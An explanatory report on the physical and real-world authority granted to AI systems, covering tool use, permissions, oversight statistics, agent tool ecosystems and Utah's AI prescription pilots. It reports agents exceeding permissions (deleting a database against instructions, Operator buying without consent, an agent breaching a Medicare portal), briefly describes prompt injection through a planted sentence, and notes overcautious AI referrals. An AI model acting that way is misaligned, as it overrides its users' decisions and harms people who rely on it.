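# How much physical control AI systems have, and who grants it

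## What does an AI system need in order to change something in the world?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs according to patterns it learned from data. Large language models, the best-known kind and the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. Other models turn camera images into steering angles, or temperature readings into forecasts. These outputs are all symbols or numbers, and they change something outside the computer only when something else acts on them, such as a person who follows the advice, a program that runs the command, or a motor that turns.

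How much physical control an AI system has depends on more than the quality of its model. Somebody has to connect the model to a database, a brokerage account, a car or a pump, and somebody has to decide which actions it may take there. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) therefore study a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, and H is the harness, the software that feeds the model information and handles its requests. E is the environment in which actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. Zhu and Cai deliberately leave out people who are affected by the system but delegated nothing to it, because those people need their own means of complaint and remedy. A change to any of the four terms can change what the system does, so a weak model with broad credentials may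 be able to do more than a strong model with no authority to act.

### From output to effect

A real installation shows most of the links between a model's output and its physical effect. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent (a model that uses tools to take actions over several steps) that changes settings on an air-handling plant, the kind that keeps industrial dry rooms almost free of moisture. Suppose the agent has to change a setpoint, the target value that the plant's controls try to hold.

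The first step is a request in a fixed form. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the developer lists the available operations and the inputs each one takes. The model then outputs a tool call, a short structured message with the name of an operation and its inputs. Separate software reads the message, runs the operation and returns the result as new input to the model, which "never runs anything on its own". The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no more tool calls.

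In the air-handling plant, that separate software includes a gate that every command must pass through. The gate checks, in order, whether the setting is on the list allowed for that run, whether the value is in the permitted range, and whether a person has recently written a value to the plant. It then limits the size of each step, the hourly and cumulative change, and how soon one change can follow another. If a command passes, the software writes the value and reads it back. It records both accepted and refused commands.

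Many outside systems also require a credential, such as a password or a digital key, before they accept a call. Machinery then makes the physical change. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this process as a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, or target value, and computes a command, and an actuator carries the command out. Actuators, such as valves, breakers and motors, turn a signal into physical change. In the air-handling plant, the language model only changes the setpoint, and an industrial controller runs the chiller and the drying unit.

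If any link is missing, the command stops there. Without a tool, the system can only describe an action. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Claude without a tool can read a receipt but cannot file it. Without a credential, the outside system refuses the call. Without an actuator, the system cannot move anything. NIST notes that typical monitoring systems have no direct connection between sensors and actuators. A person can supply the missing link, as when an alarm reports a forced door and a guard has to go and look.

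An AI system may be unable to control a device only because engineers haven't connected the two yet, and making that connection is getting faster. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common driver through which agents send "read" and "write" commands to laboratory and factory devices. Anthropic says that connecting such equipment usually takes weeks or months, and that the standard reduces this to hours or minutes. The standard does not yet work with devices that have no programming interface.

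At some point in the chain, a command usually passes from information technology (IT), the computers that store and process data, to operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. An office server can reboot after a fault, but NIST warns that even momentary downtime may be unacceptable in a running physical process. The main risks in OT include damaged equipment and loss of life, as well as the business delays that are the main risk in IT.

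### Being able to act and being authorised to act

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes four things that are often conflated in talk about what AI "can do". A *capability* is something a system can do under ideal conditions, with good prompting and enough resources. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity the system has for affecting the world, such as internet access, an email account or a robot arm. A *permission* is an authorisation to use a capability through an affordance. The *deployment context* combines what people use the system for with where they use it. For example, a model that transcribes old documents for an army and a model in that army's targeting system share an environment but have different uses, and an error in the second could kill someone.

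An AI system's affordances and permissions may not match. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can open and read a social media site but isn't permitted to post. Another system might be permitted to post but have no access to the site. The authority that matters for physical control is the set of consequential actions that a system is both permitted and technically able to take.

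Access without permission is more worrying than permission without access, because the system can still carry out the action. Stix and colleagues cite two cases in which this happened. One AI system deleted an entire database although its instructions told it not to modify the code. OpenAI's agent Operator, asked only to find the cheapest option, bought it, despite being trained to seek consent before a purchase. Each system had the capability and the affordance and lacked only permission, which was enforced through instructions or training rather than a technical barrier.

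That is a reason to examine affordances before trusting permissions. The *Playbook* recommends, in roughly this order, asking whether the task needs the affordance at all, working out every action it would enable, and cutting permissions to the minimum. Some affordances let a system gain others. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials may be able to give itself more computing resources or higher privileges. Stix and colleagues prefer to look at affordances and permissions rather than capabilities because an owner can already list what a system has access to. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let a system escape control, or at what level. Stix and colleagues concede that every such limit on access also makes the system less useful, so the pressure to loosen it will grow.

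Having permission and access does not make an action right. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes an employee who is able and formally authorised to do something but rightly holds back because the circumstances call for a second opinion. Workplaces rely heavily on such restraint, on supervision, and on the fear of losing a job, which does not apply to software.

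An authorisation can also become invalid before the system acts on it. In Shajari's example, an agent's trading order is approved and waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, but the order still executes on an approval that no longer holds. Shajari proposes numbering each state of the agent's authority and checking the number when the order takes effect, so that an order approved under version 41 fails once version 42 is in force. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker, but the problem is general, because permissions depend on conditions that can change and can expire.

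### Four grades of authority

Four levels of authority are enough to describe most AI systems for most purposes. A system with authority to *read* receives data from another system but can't change anything in it. One that *advises* makes a recommendation to a person, who decides and acts. One that *acts with approval* prepares an action that takes effect only after a person confirms it, which is known as having a human in the loop. One that *acts alone* issues commands that take effect without confirmation, though a person may be watching and may have an off-switch. A system can advise without having authority to read, since a chatbot can give advice on anything a user describes to it without access to any files.

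A single system often has several grades of authority at once, because people grant authority action by action. Anthropic's products let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let Claude read a calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts agents by the role they leave to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with it. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, an approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or an action is consequential, and an observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop. The approver role corresponds closely to acting with approval, and the observer role to acting alone. The other three have no exact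 counterpart among the grades because they describe how people and software share work. A collaborator's agent, for example, may well do its share of the tasks without asking.

The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability: a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. Autonomy is also separate from authority. In the essay's example, an agent that runs all day without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool, is highly autonomous but has no authority over anything that matters. The four grades are the better measure for questions about physical control, because they apply to a particular action on a particular machine.

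### Chat-only systems, agents and embedded systems

AI systems also differ in what turns their output into an effect. A chat-only system sends its output only to a person who reads it, while an agent sends its output to software. An embedded system is AI built into a machine such as a car or a robot, and its output moves the machine.

| Kind of system | What carries out the output | How fast | Can anyone undo the effect? |
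|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | A person | At that person's pace | There is nothing to undo until the person acts |
| Agent | Software, through tool calls | Often seconds a step, and faster through scripts | Sometimes: a backup can restore a file, but a sent email stays sent |
| Embedded | The machine's own actuators | Often within fractions of a second | Often not: braking stops a car but does not reverse a collision |

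In practice, the three overlap. During tests of the Model Hardware Standard, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked through a camera how the beam had moved. It then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser as a single command, without further reasoning by the model, so an agent had in effect produced machine control. A person could inspect that script before it ran, but would have little chance to step in once it was running. Physical work also poses difficulties at any speed. Zhu and Cai list uncertain sensing, movement errors, wear, and consequences that people can't always undo.

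### One valve, four set-ups

Suppose a water utility suspects a burst main, and an employee asks a model to close valve 14, upstream of the leak. This example varies the model's connections while keeping the model and the request the same.

The US Environmental Protection Agency warns in a fact sheet on pressure management (EPA, 2021) that closing a valve too quickly can cause "water hammer", a surge that swings between very high and very low pressure. Surges can break mains, and low pressure can draw contaminants in through cracks. A valve closes too quickly if it shuts before the pressure wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back. In a two-kilometre iron main, where the wave travels at roughly a kilometre a second, that takes about four seconds.

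With **chat only**, the model writes instructions, and someone has to go to the valve and turn it. The model has no authority, but it has some physical reach, which is the ability to affect the tangible world directly or through people, money or other machines. Its only information about the network's pressure and layout is what the employee typed, so it may name the wrong valve or leave out the advice to close it slowly. Such a mistake causes harm only if someone with access to the valve acts on it.

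With **read access to sensors**, the model receives live pressure and flow data, so its advice rests on better evidence, but it still cannot move the valve. If a faulty sensor misleads it or it fabricates a plausible reading, its recommendation will still look better founded than the chatbot's did. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries, warns that false information can lead operators into unsafe conditions, and that operators who rely on AI may miss whatever the AI misses. An attacker may also be able to use the connection, so CISA prefers that the plant push data out to the AI system without giving it standing access to the plant.

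**A command that an operator must confirm.** The model outputs a tool call to close valve 14 over ninety seconds, and the software holds it until an operator clicks to confirm. The operator may click out of habit; *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents of this kind. Even an attentive operator may be looking at the same faulty reading the model used, so CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Approval can also become stale, a problem Shajari describes. If the command waits in a queue for ten minutes after the click, firefighters may have started drawing water from the same main.

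**Direct control.** The tool call goes straight to the valve's motor, without a person deciding on the specific closure as in the other set-ups. The utility gave permission in advance, when it connected the tool. A bad reading can therefore cause the model to close the valve, and CISA cautions that problems can escalate before operators notice them. An attacker could also redirect the model by hiding a sentence in a maintenance report that it processes, a technique known as prompt injection. Reopening the valve restores the flow but does not repair a broken main or clean the water in it.

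CISA says in its guidance that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, and that operators should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Automation that acts alone is still common in such plants. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet the timing some processes require, and that simple controllers with preset rules can often do the job. A preset controller does only what its engineers set it to do, whereas a language model can request a change to any valve its tool can reach. A gate like the one in the air-handling plant would limit those requests, since it could refuse a valve that is not on the list or a movement that is too large. But it would still allow a slow, correctly formed command to close a listed valve, even if that valve supplied a hospital.

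## How much do today's AI agents do, and how closely are they watched?

Few of the AI agents in use today can control physical equipment. Most of them write, test and run software. The fullest public account of their work is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which sells one of these agents. It draws on two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public programming interface, through which thousands of customers build their own agents on Claude. This sample covers many kinds of agent but shows each call in isolation, because Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same job. The second set shows whole sessions, but only from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

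### A million tool calls

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the calls themselves, so they had Claude classify each one in context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means it appeared to be working independently.

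About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. According to Cosmic, a software vendor that summarised the study, the next largest categories were back-office automation (9.1%), marketing (4.4%), sales (4.3%) and finance (4.0%).

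The 73% includes every call with any apparent human involvement, whether or not a person approved it. When Anthropic's researchers checked a set of classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. For example, a call that moderates a user's message contains human writing, although nobody is steering the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, so the other 27%, or about 270,000 calls, is a fairly solid minimum for calls with no visible human involvement. Some customers may still have had people check the results later, outside Anthropic's view.

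The sample also counts calls rather than agents, so an agent that edits a hundred files counts a hundred times as much as one that sends a single payment. This overrepresents software work relative to the number of agents in use. File edits are among the easiest actions to undo, so the share of agents that sometimes do something irreversible could be well above 0.8%.

### The calls that nobody can undo

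In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so many of the 8,000 may have been trivial. The share still matters because agents make so many calls. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would include at least one irreversible call about 55% of the time (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster, so most jobs have none and a few have many. Reviewing every call is a poor way to find them because, as Zhu and Cai point out, the reviewer may miss the one consequential call among hundreds.

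A single call can also do great harm, some of it irreversible. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites cases in which deployed agents mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. Several of the clusters have a physical or high-stakes side:

| What the calls were for | Average risk | Average autonomy |
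|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fire emergencies and giving fire-safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

The scores are useful for comparing actions but mean little on their own. Few clusters scored high on both scales. In the laboratory and medical clusters, agents mostly appeared to follow explicit instructions, while the trading agents worked largely by themselves. The low risk score for trading shows how coarse the measure is, since the possible loss depends on how much money the agent controls.

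Some of these actions may never have happened outside a computer. Anthropic can't tell whether an exchange executed the trades, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. In the sodium case, a call to move a container might have driven a robot arm or been a step in a simulation. The clusters are good evidence that people are building or rehearsing such uses, but we can't reliably infer from them how often agents move real chemicals.

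### Less oversight, or a different kind?

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. With full auto-approval, the agent acted alone for the whole session, without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic can't see how experienced customers are on its public interface, so there it compared tasks by difficulty. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

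These numbers may mean that people are giving up oversight. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current ways of building and deploying agents make people worse at overseeing them, and that training may then reinforce the effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants tended to supervise an agent less closely as their confidence in it grew, though their attention also varied with risk, difficulty and time pressure. One interviewee complained that following an agent too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". If reduced oversight explains Anthropic's figures, people are watching agents least closely on the hardest work.

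Anthropic prefers the explanation that oversight is changing form. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Approving each step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and should relax approval only after an agent has proved reliable. The agent can create some of these points itself by asking for clarification. Claude Code stopped to do this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it.

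The rise in interruptions only weakly supports Anthropic's explanation, because it doesn't show whether people stepped in when it mattered. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Experienced users may also interrupt more simply because they take on harder tasks.

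Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, but Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that approve some commands in advance. The approval of individual steps was therefore a weaker check than the February figures suggest.

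The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them. They evidently scrutinized plans much more than commands, although they may have rejected some plans out of taste rather than caution. This fits the division of labour that Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. At ten actions per prompt, a user who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once per hundred actions.

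Supervising agents through plans and interruptions may work well for programmers but less well in other fields. Programmers can test code before releasing it, but in medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. Interrupting an agent also helps only if it happens before the agent does something irreversible.

### Software takes over the approving

Anthropic has since changed the default that its February study measured. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an automated alternative to asking the user for approval, and in August this alternative became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A classifier now checks each tool call and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's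 own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic defends the change partly with an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. For many users the new default adds a check, since 25% of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off. For users who used to approve each step, the agent now takes most actions without waiting for approval, within limits that software enforces. Users once had to grant the agent this authority themselves, but the vendor now grants it by default for new users, who can opt out. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

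OpenAI's figures for Codex, its competing agent, show the same growth in delegation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once. The share of individual users who assigned at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Inside OpenAI's research teams, agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. None of these figures measures how closely people watch the agents, but a person who runs three at once has less attention for each.

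Many organisations are more cautious than these users. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers, which found that the use of agents had risen sharply over a year but most employers still limited the agents' autonomy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of firms that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents said that their firms let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August, 56% did. Such a large drop in one month may reflect differences in who responded as much as changes in policy.

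### Beyond software

Anthropic and OpenAI can each see only their own customers. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, instead counted the tools that developers publish for any agent to use. The count covers 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools for software and IT work made up 67% of the collection, and the servers that mainly offer them accounted for 90% of downloads. That 90% is far above Anthropic's share for software engineering, partly because Stein's category is broader and partly because the download data come from registries that programmers use. Downloads also record only installations, so nobody knows how often agents then used the tools.

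Tools that act on the outside world, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in sixteen months, while the share of tools that only read data fell. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are harder to govern than tools with a single function. An owner who connects a tool for transferring cryptocurrency knows what it can do, but an agent with a browser can use any account its user's passwords unlock.

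Payments show how quickly authority can spread to a new field. Stein found 47 servers with tools for making payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. (A server here is a small program that offers one or more tools to an agent.)

Physical and medical uses remain rare in the same data. Industrial, logistics, healthcare, public-safety, regulatory and sustainability tasks together account for about 5% of the tools and 1% of downloads. The collection includes tools for navigating drones and managing medication. It leaves out whatever hospitals and factories have built privately, so the true number is higher. Even in high-stakes occupations, the public tools mostly help with the less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, can process an image but can't authorise a prescription.

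## What can AI systems do to medical records and prescriptions?

The best-documented connection between an AI system and patient records lets the system read a record but not change it. In the US state of Utah, several companies are testing AI that renews prescriptions, and since October 2026 one company has been testing AI that writes new ones.

### Reading records

In September 2026 OpenAI made it possible to connect ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical organisations, to Epic, the software many American hospitals use for patient records. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) gives examples of questions a clinician can ask, such as what has changed since a patient's last visit or which laboratory results to review before an appointment. ChatGPT reads the chart and advises the clinician in a summary that refers back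 to it.

OpenAI's guide for hospital administrators, *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, describes ChatGPT's connection to Epic medical records as "currently read-only", so ChatGPT cannot use it to update a record, place an order or message a patient. Each clinician signs in with a personal Epic account, and ChatGPT can open only the charts that the clinician could already open. These limits apply only to software that uses the approved connection, so they would not stop an intruder such as the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, which Information Age covered in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

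A read-only system can still harm patients if a clinician acts on an unsafe answer. OpenAI had physicians rate ChatGPT's responses on 27 clinical tasks, and they judged 99.1% of the responses safe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the lowest score, 97.9% across 284 tests, was for reviewing a patient's medication history and safety. That is about six unsafe answers, and overlooking a drug interaction can injure a patient. Clinicians are supposed to catch such errors by checking the chart, but doctors sometimes rely too heavily on AI advice.

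### Agents in and around Epic

Epic's own agents have more authority. The company offers Emmie for patients, Art for clinicians and Penny for billing, and hospitals can build others with its Agent Factory. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that since October these agents have been able to fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' software. Epic is also considering agents for routine visits, according to *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026).

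Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027, through the Model Context Protocol. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports that Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside developers, announced this in November but did not specify which clinical and administrative functions the agents could use. Those functions matter much more than the protocol, because an agent could use the same protocol to look up a blood test or to order a drug. Another Epic executive, Seth Howard, said that patients and health systems decide which applications connect to their information. If so, what outside agents can do will depend on which functions Epic makes available and which of those each hospital turns on.

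Brendan Keeler, a consultant on the same panel, pointed out that software working through the screen, as a person does, can sometimes reach functions that the official connection lacks. An agent using a clinician's login this way might be able to change a record even if the hospital had approved only a read-only connection.

Amazon's AI agents can manage appointments, handle prescription refills and reset passwords for patient portals, according to *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026). Handling a refill probably means passing the request to a clinician, since American law generally allows only licensed people to authorise it. Anyone who tricked an agent into resetting a patient's password could read that patient's records.

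### Utah's Doctronic pilot

Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions, has been testing since January 2026 whether AI can renew prescriptions in Utah. State and federal law technically don't let AI programs do this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its own rules, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

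The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of about 190 drugs. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and some blood thinners. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, the legal category that includes opioids.

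Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes how patients request renewals through an AI system. The patient confirms being in Utah, uploads an identity document and a selfie, pays $4, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that pools prescription records, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Next, the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It recommends a renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines and otherwise refers the case to a doctor.

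What happens to that recommendation depends on the phase of the pilot:

- In **Phase One**, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The original agreement set this for the first 250 patients.
- In **Phase Two**, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review every decision afterwards. The agreement set this for the next 1,000 patients.
- In **Phase Three**, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

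Hooper Lundy, a law firm, calls the programme the first in the country to authorise autonomous prescription renewals by AI. In practice, the AI needs approval for renewals in Phase One and acts alone only from Phase Two.

Utah has since tightened the rule for leaving Phase One. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. Simple renewals in one group therefore no longer count toward ending advance review for a riskier group.

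The pilot was still in Phase One seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Bruce (2026) still counted it among the state's pilots in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* on 9 October. Its initial term ended later that month, and continuing it required a new decision from the office, so its status in December is uncertain.

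Utah also had to decide who is responsible for a renewal. Each one carries a licensed doctor's name, and the office says this doctor is accountable. Yet under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't discipline a doctor who is involved only as the named prescriber. Injured patients can still sue. In May the office found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, and it says companies must now carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

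### Did the doctors agree with the AI?

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, on the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it. Press accounts give both 91% and 97% as the rate at which doctors agreed with the AI, and both figures come from the state's data sheet.

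Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend renewing about 72. The first doctor would accept about 66 of these, the second would accept another four, and neither would accept the remaining two. The 91% figure better indicates how often a single doctor would have sent the prescription unchanged. It may also be close to the highest possible score, because the State of Utah found that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

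The AI referred the other 28 requests to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, doctors considered 31% of these referrals, or about nine, overly cautious. The state welcomed the caution. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the five-month results would then be a less reliable guide to how the system performs.

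The results have two other weaknesses. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The numbers are also too small to reveal rare harms. About three months in, the office said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But even if 250 renewals in a drug group caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 80 (the usual statistical rule for zero events gives 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%, with 95% confidence).

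### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) told the state in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works.

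The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that a doctor was already reviewing every renewal, and it also noted that the board's role is only advisory. That review is a good answer to the objection for Phase One, but it doesn't settle it for Phase Two, when a patient may have taken the drug before a doctor sees the decision.

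The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May compares what Doctronic's AI can see with what is in a full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has obtained, but it doesn't reliably show recent blood tests, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug whose prescription is still active. The office pointed out that American doctors and pharmacists often renew drugs without a full record too. It conceded that the comparison is imperfect, since an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

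The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but did not make either compulsory. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a requirement might have excluded some of them. Going without medicine is also dangerous, and the office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription, so easier renewals could prevent at most part of that harm.

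The office justifies the softer rule partly by saying that Doctronic's list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with its proposal, in the same memorandum, to require current laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list.

The board's criticism changed the pilot. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that board members had raised concerns about, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Board members now meet regularly with the office to discuss proposals. In the longer term, Michelle Mello of Stanford worries about "scope creep", in which a company expands an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received. Pavelle has already said that Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, which it initially left out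 for safety, once the system has proved safe.

### New prescriptions for acne

Utah kept its first pilot of new prescriptions much narrower because starting a drug requires a diagnosis. Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild acne in adults and choose a treatment from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but it may not prescribe pills. It must block or refer patients who are pregnant, breastfeeding or under 18, or who have severe acne.

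*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a sample. The office's published conditions are stricter in some respects. Two doctors must independently approve each early prescription. Reaching the 100th patient may not be enough to move to the next stage, because Nolla must first show, "across hundreds of cases", that doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and that the AI has never missed a case it should have stopped.

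The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, has to meet a higher standard. Doctronic's agreement requires it to measure how often its AI agrees with doctors but doesn't set a minimum rate.

| Pilot | What the AI may prescribe | When advance review can end | Agreement with doctors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | After 250 prescriptions in a drug group, if the state approves | No figure in the agreement |
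| Legion | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | After 250 requests | Over 98% |
| Nolla | New creams and gels for mild acne | After 100 patients, if it meets the state's conditions | At least 95% |

Doctronic's 91% is below the other two companies' pass marks, although the three companies may count agreement differently. Its move to Phase Two will depend more on the state's judgement than theirs will.

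### Devices that already act alone

Some medical devices have adjusted treatment for years without a person approving each change. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures a diabetic patient's glucose every few minutes. Software predicts how the level will change, and a pump raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. A system that makes an adjustment every five minutes makes 288 a day, far too many for anyone to approve. These systems generally use fixed control formulas rather than language models, and most still need the wearer to enter meals.

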